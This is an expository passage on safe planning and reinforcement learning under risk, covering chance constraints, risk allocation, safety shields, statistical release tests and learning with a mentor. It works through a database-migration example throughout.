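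Whether a plan succeeds with probability one may be the wrong question for a safety decision. Suppose that one copy in 10,000 is damaged despite passing verification, and that the agent can test a random sample of records before it retires the original. The test detects 99% of damaged copies and never raises a false alarm. After one clean test, the chance that the copy is damaged is about one in a million. Further clean, independent tests can make that chance as small as the operator likes, but never zero, so the set of possible states still includes "damaged" and the algorithm rejects every plan that retires the original. The probabilities in this small example are easy to calculate by hand, because undecidability only rules out a single method that works for all models.

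The answer changes if the agent can sometimes learn the state for certain. Suppose it can compare the entire copy with the original, and the comparison finishes one time in five and otherwise times out harmlessly. The agent can then repeat the comparison until it finishes, copy again if it finds damage, and retire the original only when the two match. This plan never loses data and succeeds with probability 1. Asadi and colleagues study similar models in which the agent has a positive chance of learning the true state at every step. For these models, an algorithm can answer all three questions in exponential time, computing the best probability of success to any chosen accuracy. If an agent in one of these models can reach its goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1, it can also reach it with probability 1.

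## Setting a limit on the probability of failure

Sometimes every policy can reach a dead end. Suppose no engineer is available and the verification step has the bug described earlier. Of the two remaining methods, copying leads to "lost" once in 10,000 attempts and overwriting once in 1,000, so neither an all-outcomes plan nor a probability-one plan exists. If the customer still wants the database moved, the operator has to decide how much risk to accept.

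### The highest chance of success

One answer is to take the smallest risk available. Let *P*(*s*) be the highest probability with which any policy reaches the goal from state *s*. It is 1 in goal states and 0 in dead ends, and everywhere else

*P*(*s*) = max over *a* of Σ Pr(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · *P*(*s′*).

For the database, *P*(start) is the larger of 0.999, for overwriting, and 0.9 + 0.0999 × *P*(start), for copying. If the agent keeps copying until the job ends, *P*(start) is 0.9 ÷ 0.9001, or about 0.99989. This is larger than 0.999, so the agent copies.

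The equation can have false solutions. If the agent could also wait, waiting would give *P*(start) = *P*(start), which any number satisfies, including 1. A program avoids this error by starting from 0 in every state outside the goal and applying the equation repeatedly. Faster methods, such as the algorithm by Kolobov and colleagues, start from an overestimate and have to search for loops such as waiting.

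Many policies may share the highest chance of success, and some are much slower than others. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (2023) tests this on a robot that slides on a frozen lake with holes in the ice. In one layout, the best possible chance of reaching the target was 91%. Storm, a program that verifies probabilistic models, returned a policy with that chance that averaged 149,358 steps in successful runs, while another policy with the same chance averaged 13.

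To fix this, the planner first deletes every action that lowers the chance of success. It then looks for the remaining policy with the lowest expected cost, counting only the runs that reach the goal. In those runs, action *a* leads from *s* to *s′* with probability Pr(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · *P*(*s′*) ÷ *P*(*s*), since runs that move to a promising state are more likely to succeed. These new probabilities sum to 1 and are zero for dead ends, so the standard methods for stochastic shortest-path problems apply.

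Maximising the chance of success is not always the same as minimising the chance of harm. A climber who turns back on Mount Everest fails to reach the summit, just like one who dies on the way up. A policy that maximises the chance of reaching the summit therefore never turns back while any chance remains. To prevent this, the designer can count getting home alive as a goal or limit the probability of death separately.

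### A price on failure

Another answer is to add a finite penalty *D* for failure to the other costs, as for the missed concert. Kolobov and colleagues point out a flaw in applying *D* only in dead ends. A state from which the agent has a tiny chance of reaching the goal, with a high-cost last action, can then have a higher cost than a dead end. They instead let the agent give up in any state for the same penalty *D*, which turns the problem into an ordinary shortest-path problem with one extra action.

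With the bug, the expected total is 1 + 0.001*D* hours for overwriting and about 3.33 + 0.000111*D* hours for copying, where *D* is the penalty in hours for losing the database. The two are equal when *D* is about 2,625. The agent overwrites if the penalty is lower than this and copies if it is higher. Copying is also what it would choose if it only maximised its chance of success.

Kolobov and colleagues prove a general version of this. Every model has a threshold above which any finite penalty for dead ends gives the same best policies as the infinite-penalty rule, which puts the chance of success before cost. Below the threshold, this is not guaranteed. In their example, a gamble costs 1 and ends in a dead end half the time, while a safe action costs 3. With a penalty of 4, both cost 3 on average, so the planner may choose either.

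Their theorem needs an exception for ties. The infinite-price rule ignores the cost of failed runs, but a finite price is added to that cost. Suppose a steady policy costs 2 in every run and succeeds half the time. An erratic policy also succeeds half the time, but half of its runs cost nothing and succeed 90% of the time, while the other half cost 10 and succeed 10% of the time. Its successful runs cost 1 on average, but the average over all its runs is 5. The infinite-price rule selects the erratic policy, and every finite price above 40 selects the steady one. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) describes a later rule that keeps the highest chance of success but also counts the cost of failed runs.

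Kolobov and colleagues say there is no known principled way to choose the penalty *D*, but they found it easy to guess. On 21 benchmark problems, most with unavoidable dead ends, a penalty of 500 gave the same policies as an infinite penalty. Solving the problems with the finite penalty was at least ten times faster, and raising the penalty to 500 million changed the running time by a factor of at most 1.5.

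Guessing a penalty for failure works less well when the operator wants a particular level of risk. In 100 trials, Ono and colleagues placed an obstacle at random and planned a path with a penalty for hitting it. With a penalty of 1, the path always went straight through the obstacle. With a penalty of 10, the chance of a collision ranged from 9.6% to 100%, depending on the obstacle's position. With a penalty of 100, it still ranged from 0.9% to 12%.

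An infinite penalty for failure can also be far too strict. If the engineer is available, it makes the agent call them every time, spending nearly 17 extra hours per job to remove a 0.011% risk of losing the database. That is reasonable only if preventing the loss of a database is worth more than about 150,000 hours. Otsubo criticises rules of this kind as too conservative and instead looks for the most efficient policy whose probability of failure stays below a chosen number.

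### The chance-constrained MDP

A *chance-constrained MDP* is an MDP with a set of harmful states, a number of steps *h* and a limit δ. The task is to find the policy with the lowest average cost, or the highest average reward, among those whose probability of entering a harmful state within *h* steps is at most δ.

To check a given policy, a program calculates the risk backwards from the last step. Let ρₖ(*s*) be the probability of harm when the agent is in state *s* with *k* steps left. It is 1 in every harmful state, and ρ₀(*s*) is 0 in every other state. In a harmless state with steps left,

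ρₖ(*s*) = Σ Pr(*s′* | *s*, π(*s*)) · ρₖ₋₁(*s′*),

where π(*s*) is the action that the policy takes in *s*. Khonji uses a slightly more general version, in which each state *s* has its own probability of failure *r*(*s*), and the right-hand side becomes *r*(*s*) plus 1 − *r*(*s*) times the sum.

The rest of the example uses the original model, in which copying cannot lose data. Suppose a policy copies once and overwrites if the copy fails. After a failed copy, one step is left and the risk is 0.1%. At the start, two steps are left and the risk is 0.1 × 0.1%, or 0.01%.

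The same definition covers dead ends. Khonji notes that a designer can count every state outside the goal at the last step as a failure, so that δ limits the chance of not reaching the goal in time.

Finding the best policy is harder than checking one. In an ordinary MDP, the planner can choose the best action in each state without considering the policy's actions in other states. When the total risk is limited, whether the agent can take a risky action in one state depends on how much risk it takes in all the others.

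### Solving it by linear programming

The standard method handles all the states at once. Let *x*(*s*, *a*) be the average number of times that the agent takes action *a* in state *s* during a run. These numbers must balance, so that for every state in which the agent can still act,

Σₐ *x*(*s*, *a*) = [1 if *s* is the start] + Σ *x*(*s′*, *a′*) · Pr(*s* | *s′*, *a′*).

The left side counts the agent's departures from *s*, and the right side counts its arrivals. The average cost is the sum of *x*(*s*, *a*) times the cost of each action. The risk is the sum of *x*(*s*, *a*) times the probability that the action causes harm. Because a run ends at the first harmful event, that sum equals the probability of harm. All these expressions are linear, so a linear-programming solver can find the values of *x* that minimize the average cost while keeping the risk at or below δ. In state *s*, the agent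 then chooses action *a* with probability *x*(*s*, *a*) divided by the sum of *x* over all actions in *s*.

Suppose that the limit for one job is 0.05%. If the agent overwrites *u* times and copies *v* times on average, the balance is *u* + *v* = 1 + 0.1*v*, the time is *u* + 3*v* hours and the risk is 0.001*u*. The limit allows *u* to be at most 0.5, and *u* = 0.5 gives *v* ≈ 0.56 and a time of 2.17 hours. The agent can achieve these averages by tossing a fair coin before the job, overwriting on heads and copying until it works on tails. Copying alone takes 3.33 hours. Without a coin, the best permitted policy is to copy once and overwrite if that fails, which takes 3.1 hours and uses only a fifth of the permitted risk.

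The coin toss is never better than both overwriting and copying, whatever the penalty for failure. Overwriting saves 2.33 hours and adds a risk of 0.1%, so the agent always overwrites if the penalty for a loss is below about 2,333 hours and always copies if it is above. At exactly that penalty, all these policies are equally good. In *Vulcan*, Ayton and Williams (2018) give an example with three actions in which the best permitted action is not the best choice under any penalty.

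Linear programming takes time polynomial in the size of the model, but it has to process every state. It also relies on random choices, and Khonji reports that without them the problem is NP-hard even for two steps. A similar difficulty arises if an operator must decide which of many databases of different sizes to overwrite. Each overwrite saves some time but adds some risk, and choosing the best set within a limit on total risk is the knapsack problem, a standard NP-hard problem.

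Khonji's algorithm finds deterministic policies whose reward is within any chosen fraction of the best possible. For each state, it rounds the possible future rewards to a manageable number of levels and stores the lowest risk at which the agent can earn each level. The guarantee requires that only a few states at any time can lead to the same later states.

### Searching instead of listing

Some problems have too many states to list. For example, an underwater vehicle that collects samples uses each one to decide where to go next, so every sequence of moves and measurements leads to a different state. Ayton and Williams designed the planner Vulcan for such problems. It samples possible futures and concentrates on promising ones.

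Vulcan replaces the limit on the whole policy with a test of each complete run without harm. For a run whose actions have risks *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, Vulcan calculates the probability *q* = (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)… that none of them causes harm, and then the score (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*. Ayton and Williams prove that the average score over all runs, with harmful runs counted as zero, equals the policy's probability of failure. The policy therefore meets the limit if every run scores at most δ.

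Passing the test is sufficient but not necessary for meeting the limit. In the database example, the policy that copies once and overwrites after a failure has a risk of 0.01%. But the run in which the copy fails and the overwrite succeeds has a score of 0.001 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.1%, so Vulcan would reject the policy under a limit of 0.05%.

In the tests by Ayton and Williams, this strictness reduced the reward only slightly. An agent could make up to ten plays on three slot machines, each of which could break down and end the game, with a 1.25% limit on the probability of failure. RAO*, a search method that relies on advance estimates of reward and risk, needed 3,516 seconds to find the best policy. Vulcan needed 310 seconds to find complete policies every time, and their average reward was 1.2% below the best. In games with up to seven plays, RAO* was about twice as fast as Vulcan.

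The largest test was a simulated vehicle that made nine moves among obstacles, with eight directions and four possible measurements per move. This gives 32⁹, or about 3.5 × 10¹³, possible histories, and Vulcan returned a policy after three minutes on a desktop processor. A guarantee for a single policy has to cover only 4⁹, or 262,144, complete histories, because the policy determines the direction of every move. If the search stops before it has examined all of these, the guarantee applies only to the part it has examined. In the slot-machine game, short runs sometimes returned policies that looked better than they were, because the search had not yet found the outcomes that broke the limit.

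Otsubo's newer method allows random choices and has no fixed number of steps. It replaces "the agent never reaches the goal" with "the agent has not reached the goal when a random clock stops the run", where the clock has a small chance of stopping the run at each step. This approximation overstates the risk because it counts a few slow runs as failures along with every run that never arrives. A policy that meets the limit under the approximation therefore also meets the real one. The overstatement disappears as the chance of stopping approaches zero. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the database agent may overwrite in only 39% of jobs instead of 50%. The solution is again a lottery over policies that make no random choices themselves.

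### Dividing the risk among steps

Designers can also divide the total limit into smaller ones, as in the earlier example of a trajectory whose *T* steps each receive a share δ/*T*. This works because the total risk is at most the sum of the separate risks, a rule called Boole's inequality. The shares need not be equal, and choosing them well is called *risk allocation*.

Suppose an agent must move ten databases, and the probability of losing any of them must be at most 0.5%. It can overwrite five, at a risk of 0.1% each, and copy the others, which takes 21.7 hours on average, compared with 33.3 hours for copying all ten. If each job is instead allowed an equal share of the risk, 0.05%, the agent can't begin any job by overwriting. Without randomizing, its best option is then to try copying each database once and overwrite it if the copy fails, which takes 31 hours on average. If the agent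 may toss a coin to choose between overwriting and copying for each job, equal shares are no worse than unequal ones, since each job then takes 2.17 hours on average.

If the five overwrites fail independently, the inequality overstates the risk only slightly, because the true probability of any loss is 0.499%, almost the full limit. Ono and colleagues show that the overstatement is zero if no two failures can happen together, and largest if they all happen together. In that case, *N* equal shares add up to δ, but the true risk is only δ/*N*. The inequality holds for any dependence between the failures, so the operator doesn't need to know how they are related.

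For a vehicle, the share of risk assigned to each step determines the safety margin at that step. If the error in the vehicle's position follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a 0.1% risk of hitting a wall requires a margin of about 3.1σ. Ono and colleagues use the example of a racing driver, who gains time by cutting close to the wall at a corner but not on a straight. Suppose the total risk is limited to 1% over ten steps, one of which is at the corner. Equal shares give a margin of 3.1σ at every step. Assigning 0.9% to the corner and dividing the rest equally among the other nine steps reduces the margin at the corner to 2.4σ and increases it to only 3.7σ elsewhere.

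To measure the benefit, Ono and colleagues planned 100 ten-step paths around a randomly placed obstacle, with a 1% limit on the probability of failure. They estimated each plan's true probability from a million simulated runs.

| Method | Average probability of failure | Average cost | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised shares | 0.96% | 0.666 | 55 seconds |
| Equal shares | 0.022% | 0.726 | 0.4 seconds |
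| Planning on 100 sampled disturbances | 12.4% | 0.635 | 42 seconds |

Optimised risk shares used almost all of the permitted risk and gave a better (lower) objective value than equal shares in all 100 cases. The sampling method appears to give the lowest values only because its plans broke the risk limit. Its accuracy improves with more samples, but one problem took about 75 minutes with 300 samples, and the computer ran out of memory with 1,000.

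The full planner, p-Sulu, also decides when the vehicle should reach each point on its route. It searches through possible schedules, discards those that can't beat the best plan found so far, and allocates the risk for the rest. Ono and colleagues tested it on three simulated versions of the flight from Provincetown to Bedford, with three no-fly zones. They limited the chance of missing a runway to 10%, of missing the scenic areas to 10%, and of entering a no-fly zone to 0.01%. An older planner that ignored wind produced flights with a 23% to 37% chance of entering a no-fly zone, compared with less than 0.003% for p-Sulu. The p-Sulu flights would use roughly 11% to 14% more fuel, and planning them took 1 to 6.5 minutes.

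The guarantee applies only to the moments when the planner checks the position. In one test, Ono and colleagues saw a path that appeared to cut across an obstacle between two checks. The aircraft planner checks once a minute, and the aircraft can fly 15 kilometres between checks at its top speed of 250 metres per second. A designer therefore has to widen the margins or check more often, which makes planning take longer because it adds steps.

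Ono and colleagues also applied p-Sulu to an unmanned Japanese cargo spacecraft approaching the International Space Station, where even a slow collision could be fatal. The spacecraft starts five kilometres behind the station and moves to a point 500 metres below it, following a prescribed safety sequence. The method therefore isn't limited to aircraft, but it requires a linear model of the vehicle's motion and disturbances that follow a bell curve.

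### Coin tosses, sharp limits and leftover risk

Tossing a coin to decide whether to risk a disaster strikes many people as irresponsible, even though it doesn't raise the average risk. The operator of thousands of databases can expect to lose as many as under any other policy with a 0.05% risk. But once the coin has come up heads, the customer's risk is 0.1%, twice the limit. An operator who sees heads has a good reason to toss again, and tossing until the coin comes up tails amounts to always copying. Ayton and Williams add that policies without random choices are easier to interpret and repeat, and that random ones are hard to carry out reliably when several agents have to coordinate.

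Forbidding the agent to flip a coin also has a drawback, because it can spread the risk unevenly. If the agent overwrites five databases out of ten, five customers bear a risk of 0.1% each and the others bear none. If it flips a coin for each job to decide whether to overwrite, every customer bears a risk of 0.05%. Which is better depends on whether the operator must meet the limit for each customer or for all of them together.

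A small change in the limit can also change the plan completely. Without a coin, the database agent needs 3.1 hours under a limit of 0.099% and one hour under a limit of 0.1%. In an indoor test by Ono and colleagues, a vehicle could take a narrow passage or a detour. Its path cost was 1.21 with a limit of 10%, 3.64 with 1% and 3.84 with 0.1%. Tightening the limit from 10% to 1% tripled the cost, but tightening it again to 0.1% added only about 5%. It is therefore worth computing plans for several limits before choosing one.

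Ayton and Williams object to fixed limits for a related reason. A low limit makes an exploring vehicle avoid valuable samples near obstacles, while a high one lets it take large risks for slightly better samples. Their Vulcan algorithm therefore allows the limit to rise with the expected reward. This suits a vehicle that its owner is willing to lose. It is harder to defend when other people bear the harm, because the agent is then allowed to put them in more danger when its owner stands to gain more.

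The last objection is that a planner treats the limit as a budget. An optimal plan takes any risk the limit allows if doing so saves anything. After five overwrites, the database agent has about 0.001% of its 0.5% limit left, because the true risk is slightly below the sum of the individual risks. That is just enough to let it overwrite a sixth database if two copies of that database have failed, which would save 84 seconds on average. Under a 0.5% limit, the planner treats a 0.49% risk as no worse than zero, which is rarely what the operator means.

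An operator can avoid this by combining the limit with a penalty for losses. The planner then minimises time plus the expected penalty, subject to the limit. If the penalty for losing a database is 5,000 hours, the agent copies all ten, since overwriting would save only 2.33 hours per job and add an expected penalty of five hours. The limit affects the plan only if the penalty is too low. The expected penalty and the check against the limit both still depend on the estimated 0.1% risk of losing a database when overwriting.

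## Training a policy and saying how safe it is

Linear programming and search compute a policy from a model of what each action does. When nobody has such a model, or the model has too many states to process, designers usually train the policy by trial and error and then have to say how safe the result is. They can limit the average harm during training, add a component that blocks unsafe actions, or release the trained policy only if it passes a statistical test. Trial and error can itself do harm, and an agent that starts with no knowledge cannot be sure of avoiding it.

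### Limiting average harm

Solving a *constrained MDP*, as Khonji defines it, means finding the policy with the highest expected reward that keeps expected cost within a limit. A learning agent doesn't know the probabilities, so it estimates the expected totals from the reward and cost it receives after each step of its runs. A common method subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and raises the weight when the average cost exceeds the limit. *Constrained policy optimisation*, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead changes the policy in small updates, choosing each one so that the estimated cost stays within the limit. In theory, the true cost can still exceed the limit by a margin that shrinks as the updates get smaller.

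Neither method needs a world model, but both depend on estimates from a limited number of runs. Suppose the database agent always overwrites, its true loss rate is 0.1%, and the limit is 0.15%. If each estimate uses 300 runs, 74% of the estimates contain no loss and put the rate at zero. The rest contain at least one loss, so they put the rate at 0.33% or higher, more than twice the limit. During training, the policy therefore appears to exceed the limit about a quarter of the time, although it meets it.

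The estimated cost may also measure something other than the probability of loss. If a loss has a cost of 1 and can happen only once per run, the average cost equals the probability of loss, unless the algorithm discounts. Discounting multiplies a cost at step *k* by γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1. The table gives the discounted cost of a policy that is certain to destroy the data at a given step.

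| Step of the loss | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.37 | 0.90 |

With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 0.01 on discounted cost, a policy that always destroys the database at step 500 passes. A policy with a 0.01% risk at every step also passes, with a discounted cost of 0.0098, but it has a 9.5% chance of causing a loss within 1,000 steps and a 63% chance within 10,000.

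Discounting by 0.99 per step is equivalent to running a clock that stops with probability 1% at each step, and so after 100 steps on average. The chance that the clock is still running after *k* steps is 0.99ᵏ, so the discounted cost is the probability that the loss happens before it stops. Discounting understates the risk because it ignores all harm after that point, whereas Otsubo's random clock overstates it.

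*Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) presents RAlph, a planner that discounts the reward but applies an undiscounted chance constraint to the whole run. At each step, RAlph samples a tree of possible futures, uses a trained predictor to estimate the reward and risk beyond the tree, and solves a small linear program to choose the next action.

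RAlph also updates the limit during the run. Suppose the agent may lose the database with probability at most 0.01%, and it first makes a copy, which fails 10% of the time. If the copy fails, and the plan involved no risk in the other 90% of cases, the agent can now use all of the allowed risk. Its limit becomes 0.01% ÷ 10%, or 0.1%, which is just enough to allow the overwrite.

Brázdil and colleagues ran RAlph on models with up to about 6.5 million states. An earlier method, which guarantees that its limits are met by solving linear programs over all states, had reported results on at most 752 states. RAlph lacks that guarantee because its risk estimate is only as accurate as its predictor, although the trained policies behaved well in the experiments.

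### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out, without changing the training method. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced the logical version for reinforcement learning in 2018. A program first finds the states from which the agent can avoid harm forever, whichever outcomes occur. The shield then allows an action only if all its possible outcomes are among those states. This requires knowing every possible outcome of each action, but not the probabilities, and it works for any policy, including a neural network that nobody can interpret. In the database example, the shield blocks overwriting and allows copying and calling the engineer.

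An agent can train behind a shield from the first step without causing any of the harms represented in the model. The operator should keep the shield after training. If the shield only replaces bad actions and adds no penalty, the agent never experiences their consequences and has no reason to avoid them once the shield is removed.

The logical shield is as strict as any worst-case guarantee. If the verification bug can destroy data once in 10,000 copies, the shield blocks copying too, and every job goes to the engineer. Jansen and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with a probabilistic shield, which needs an MDP. It calculates the smallest possible risk of harm from each state, and the risk of each action if the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. It allows an action if its risk is at most a chosen multiple of the smallest risk. With the bug and no engineer, the smallest risk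 is 0.011% and the risk of overwriting is 0.1%, about nine times as much. The shield therefore allows overwriting if the multiple is ten and blocks it if the multiple is five. If the engineer is available, the smallest risk is zero, so the shield blocks every risky action, as the logical one does.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows that this kind of shield does not enforce any overall limit on risk. In its example, the agent passes through three states. The last carries an unavoidable 10% risk, and in each of the first two the agent can choose an action that adds a 10% risk. Either choice alone raises the total risk from 10% to 19%, so a shield that allows the risk to double permits both. An agent that takes both has a total risk of 27%. This happens because the shield's test for each action assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible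 afterwards, but the shield does not enforce that assumption.

They also prove that no shield can enforce a limit between 0 and 1 in every model without sometimes blocking a policy that meets it. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent into a left or a right room, each with one harmless and one fatal action, and the limit on the risk of death is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to die. The shield's only inputs are the room that came up and the action the agent proposes there. If it allows the fatal action in both rooms, it allows the policy that is certain to die. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with the policy that takes the action only in that room, which meets the limit.

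A shield that enforces the limit must therefore fix in advance where the agent may take risks, much as a planner divides a risk limit among the steps of a flight. Heck and colleagues build such shields from the agent's own behaviour. The shield begins by allowing only the safest actions. After each run, it checks each choice it blocked and allows that choice in future runs if even the riskiest policy it would then permit stays within the limit. The shield must not update during a run, because it could then approve the fatal action in whichever room came up.

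In the tests, agents trained only to maximize reward acted in models of a device that manages its own power and a drone that delivers parcels. "Allowed" is the share of an agent's choices that the shield left unchanged.

| Model and limit | Risk without a shield | Strict shield: risk, allowed | Probabilistic shield: risk, allowed | Shield built from runs: risk, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 5% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, about 100% | 4.7%, 84% |
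| Drone, 5% | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 0.1%, 21% | 4.9%, 25% |
| Drone, 20% | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, about 100% | 16.0%, 54% |
| Larger drone model, 20% | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% |

The probabilistic shield here compares risks by their difference rather than their ratio. In two of these rows it did nothing, and the agent broke the limit. In the last row it kept the risk lower than the new shield did and allowed more choices, but the operator could not have relied on that beforehand. The new shield kept to the limit each time, though at 5% the drone could make only a quarter of its choices freely. The new shield handled at least 700 decisions a second, and the largest model had about 87,000 states.

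All of these shields require the MDP to be known exactly, which is rarely the case when designers choose to train a policy. Several recent methods therefore learn the shield as well as the policy. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate the transition probabilities while the agent explores and compute the shield from the estimate. They say that when to recompute the shield and how to balance exploration against safety are open problems.

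The database example shows why that balance is hard. Suppose a cautious shield allows overwriting only when there is 95% confidence that the loss rate is at most 0.15%. This requires 1,996 overwrites without a loss, and at the true loss rate of 0.1%, there is an 86% chance that at least one of those attempts destroys a database. The shield also can't collect this evidence on live data, because it blocks the first attempt. If it instead uses the observed average loss rate, a single overwrite without a loss is enough for it to rate overwriting as perfectly safe.

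Other methods use no model and instead train a *critic*, a function that learns from experience to estimate the risk of an action. *ProSh* (2025) keeps an agent within its limit during training, but the formal guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy, and the theory covers only environments in which every action has a single possible outcome. Copying or overwriting a database can have several outcomes, so the theory does not cover either. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to estimate whether a whole sequence of actions will end safely. Earlier model-free shields looked only one or a few steps ahead. In simulated navigation tasks, agents were considerably safer during training than with a step-by-step shield and did the task equally well. This is evidence that a learned shield reduces accidents, but it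 does not establish a limit on their probability.

### Releasing a policy only if it passes a test

A designer can also leave training unrestricted and check the policy for safety afterwards. An algorithm that Thomas and colleagues published in 2019 splits its data into two parts. It uses the first to find a promising policy and the second to calculate a confidence bound on that policy's harm. It returns the policy if the bound is under the limit, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. The chance of returning a policy that breaks the limit is at most a chosen level, such as 5%, whatever method produced it.

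As with any confidence bound, the test data must resemble the real jobs and must not have influenced the choice of candidate. If a designer tests ten unsafe candidates on separate data, each at the 95% level, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 40%. To keep that chance to 5%, each test has to use 99.5% confidence. For a limit of 1%, this raises the number of failure-free runs required for each candidate from 299 to 528.

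The share of released policies that are unsafe depends on how good the candidates were before the test, which the confidence level doesn't take into account. The share can therefore be much higher than 5% even if the test has only a 5% chance of passing an unsafe policy. Suppose a company wants failure rates of at most 1%, tests 100 candidates once each, and releases those with no failures in 299 runs. Ninety of the candidates have failure rates just above 1%, and ten have a rate of 0.1%. On average, about 4.5 of the ninety and 7.4 of the ten pass, so about 38% of the released policies exceed the limit.

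If running the candidate policy is too dangerous, the designer can reweight the logs of an older policy, as in importance sampling. If the old policy overwrote one database in ten at random, and the candidate always overwrites, the designer counts each logged overwrite ten times. The method fails on long tasks because too few logs match the candidate at every step. If the two policies agree on only one action in ten, a ten-step match occurs once in ten billion runs. If the old policy never overwrote anything, its logs contain no information about overwriting.

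### Why a learner can't rule out harm it has never seen

Suppose a vendor releases a new command for moving databases, and nobody has run it yet. Imagine two possible worlds that differ only in what the command does. In the first it moves any database in a minute, and in the second it permanently destroys the data. An agent without prior knowledge has to work in either world.

Until the agent runs the command, everything it observes has the same probability in both worlds, so the probability *p* that it ever runs the command is also the same. In the second world the agent destroys a database with probability *p*, and in the first world it misses the benefit with probability 1 − *p*. If the agent must keep the risk of loss at or below 0.01% in both worlds, it will miss the benefit at least 99.99% of the time in the first. More practice with the other methods doesn't help, because those methods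 behave the same way in both worlds.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They point out that most reinforcement learning theory avoids it by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake. Some of the theory does so through its definition of *regret*, the reward an agent loses compared with a reference policy. If the comparison restarts from the agent's present state, an agent that has destroyed everything has no regret from then on, because no action could improve matters.

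A learner required to find the best policy in every possible environment can't stay safe. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a 2021 proof that such an agent must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

An agent with a low average error rate can still be unsafe if a single error is irreversible. Suppose an agent that will act for *T* steps has a 1/√*T* risk of such an error at each step. Its average risk per step approaches zero as *T* grows, which would satisfy many learning guarantees. But when *T* is 10,000, the risk is 1% per step, and the agent is practically certain to make an irreversible error.

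### Exploring from safe ground

The two-worlds argument assumes that the agent knows nothing about the command beforehand. The designer can supply this knowledge, for example through a logical shield that lists what each action can do. Some algorithms need less prior knowledge. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes two that provably respect safety limits they don't know at the start. Both assume that the agent begins with a policy that meets the limits by a margin, that someone periodically resets the agent to the start, and that the agent can observe the safety costs.

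The spare room allows exploration. In the original model, copying never loses data, so if the limit is 0.01% per job, the agent can copy by default and try the new command in one job out of 10,000, chosen at random. Even if the command always destroys the data, the average risk per job stays within the limit. Learning this way is slow, because the 299 clean trials that would show a failure rate of at most 1% take about three million jobs, unless the agent tries the command more often as evidence accumulates.

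Another approach is to explore only where the agent can turn back. In Moldovan and Abbeel's 2012 work on safe exploration, the agent takes an action only if its current beliefs make it likely enough that it can return to where it started. The agent still needs a source for those beliefs, and if it wrongly believes that the new command is reversible, it will run the command. A 2021 proposal by Grinsztajn and colleagues, which Plaut and colleagues also describe, learns reversibility from the order of events. If one situation always comes before another, the step between them is probably one-way. This method has no formal guarantee on regret, and it can't be used to assess a step that nobody has taken.

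Making the action reversible is often easier. If the operator takes a backup before each job and checks that it can be restored, destroying the database just causes a delay, and the two worlds differ only in how much time the agent loses. The command must not be able to reach the backup. The agent at PocketOS reportedly could.

If none of this is available, the agent can decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that either follows a standard policy or does nothing, with no limit on how bad an error can be. An algorithm that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out where acting would help, so low regret is impossible. When the situations are independent draws from one distribution, a cautious algorithm achieves low regret, but its guarantee weakens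 exponentially with the number of features that describe a situation.

### Asking a mentor

A mentor is a person or trusted program that the agent can ask what to do. The agent can then learn about a dangerous action without trying it. In the database example, the engineer could say "don't run that command on this server".

Asking a mentor for help only sometimes is not enough to avoid catastrophe in general, even when similar situations call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues (2024) prove this by dividing a line from 0 to 1 into many short sections. Each section has its own correct action, and the agent learns nothing about the others by asking about one. Each wrong action does little harm because the sections are short, but the harms add up. With 10,000 sections, a million steps and 100 questions, the agent has to guess in at least 99% of the sections. At the steepest slope the construction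 allows, its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about four in a million, although the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

Better guarantees are possible if an ordinary learning algorithm could learn the mentor's behaviour in a setting without catastrophes. The 2024 algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies and gives less weight to those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It asks the mentor occasionally at random, and also whenever the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. The learning keeps the number of mistakes small, and the second rule limits the harm from each mistake, because the agent acts alone only when the mentor has chosen the same action in a very similar situation. As the number of steps grows, both the total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which the agent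 asks approach zero.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in an MDP where changes may be permanent. The agent does nearly as well as its mentor, and its questions again become rarer. The bound on questions grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of features that describe a state. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps for one feature, 534,000 for ten and 934,000 for a hundred. Any realistic description of a server has many features, so the bound does not rule out an agent that asks at almost every step.

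The proofs also assume that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are. If its features omit free disk space, the agent can't tell a server with a full disk from one where copying worked, so it copies without asking. Plaut and colleagues write that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that initial recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions the agent asks.

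The agent in these results cannot be safer than the mentor it asks, but it can perform better. In a 2019 result by Kosoy, which they also report, an agent in a finite world approaches the best possible reward if its mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

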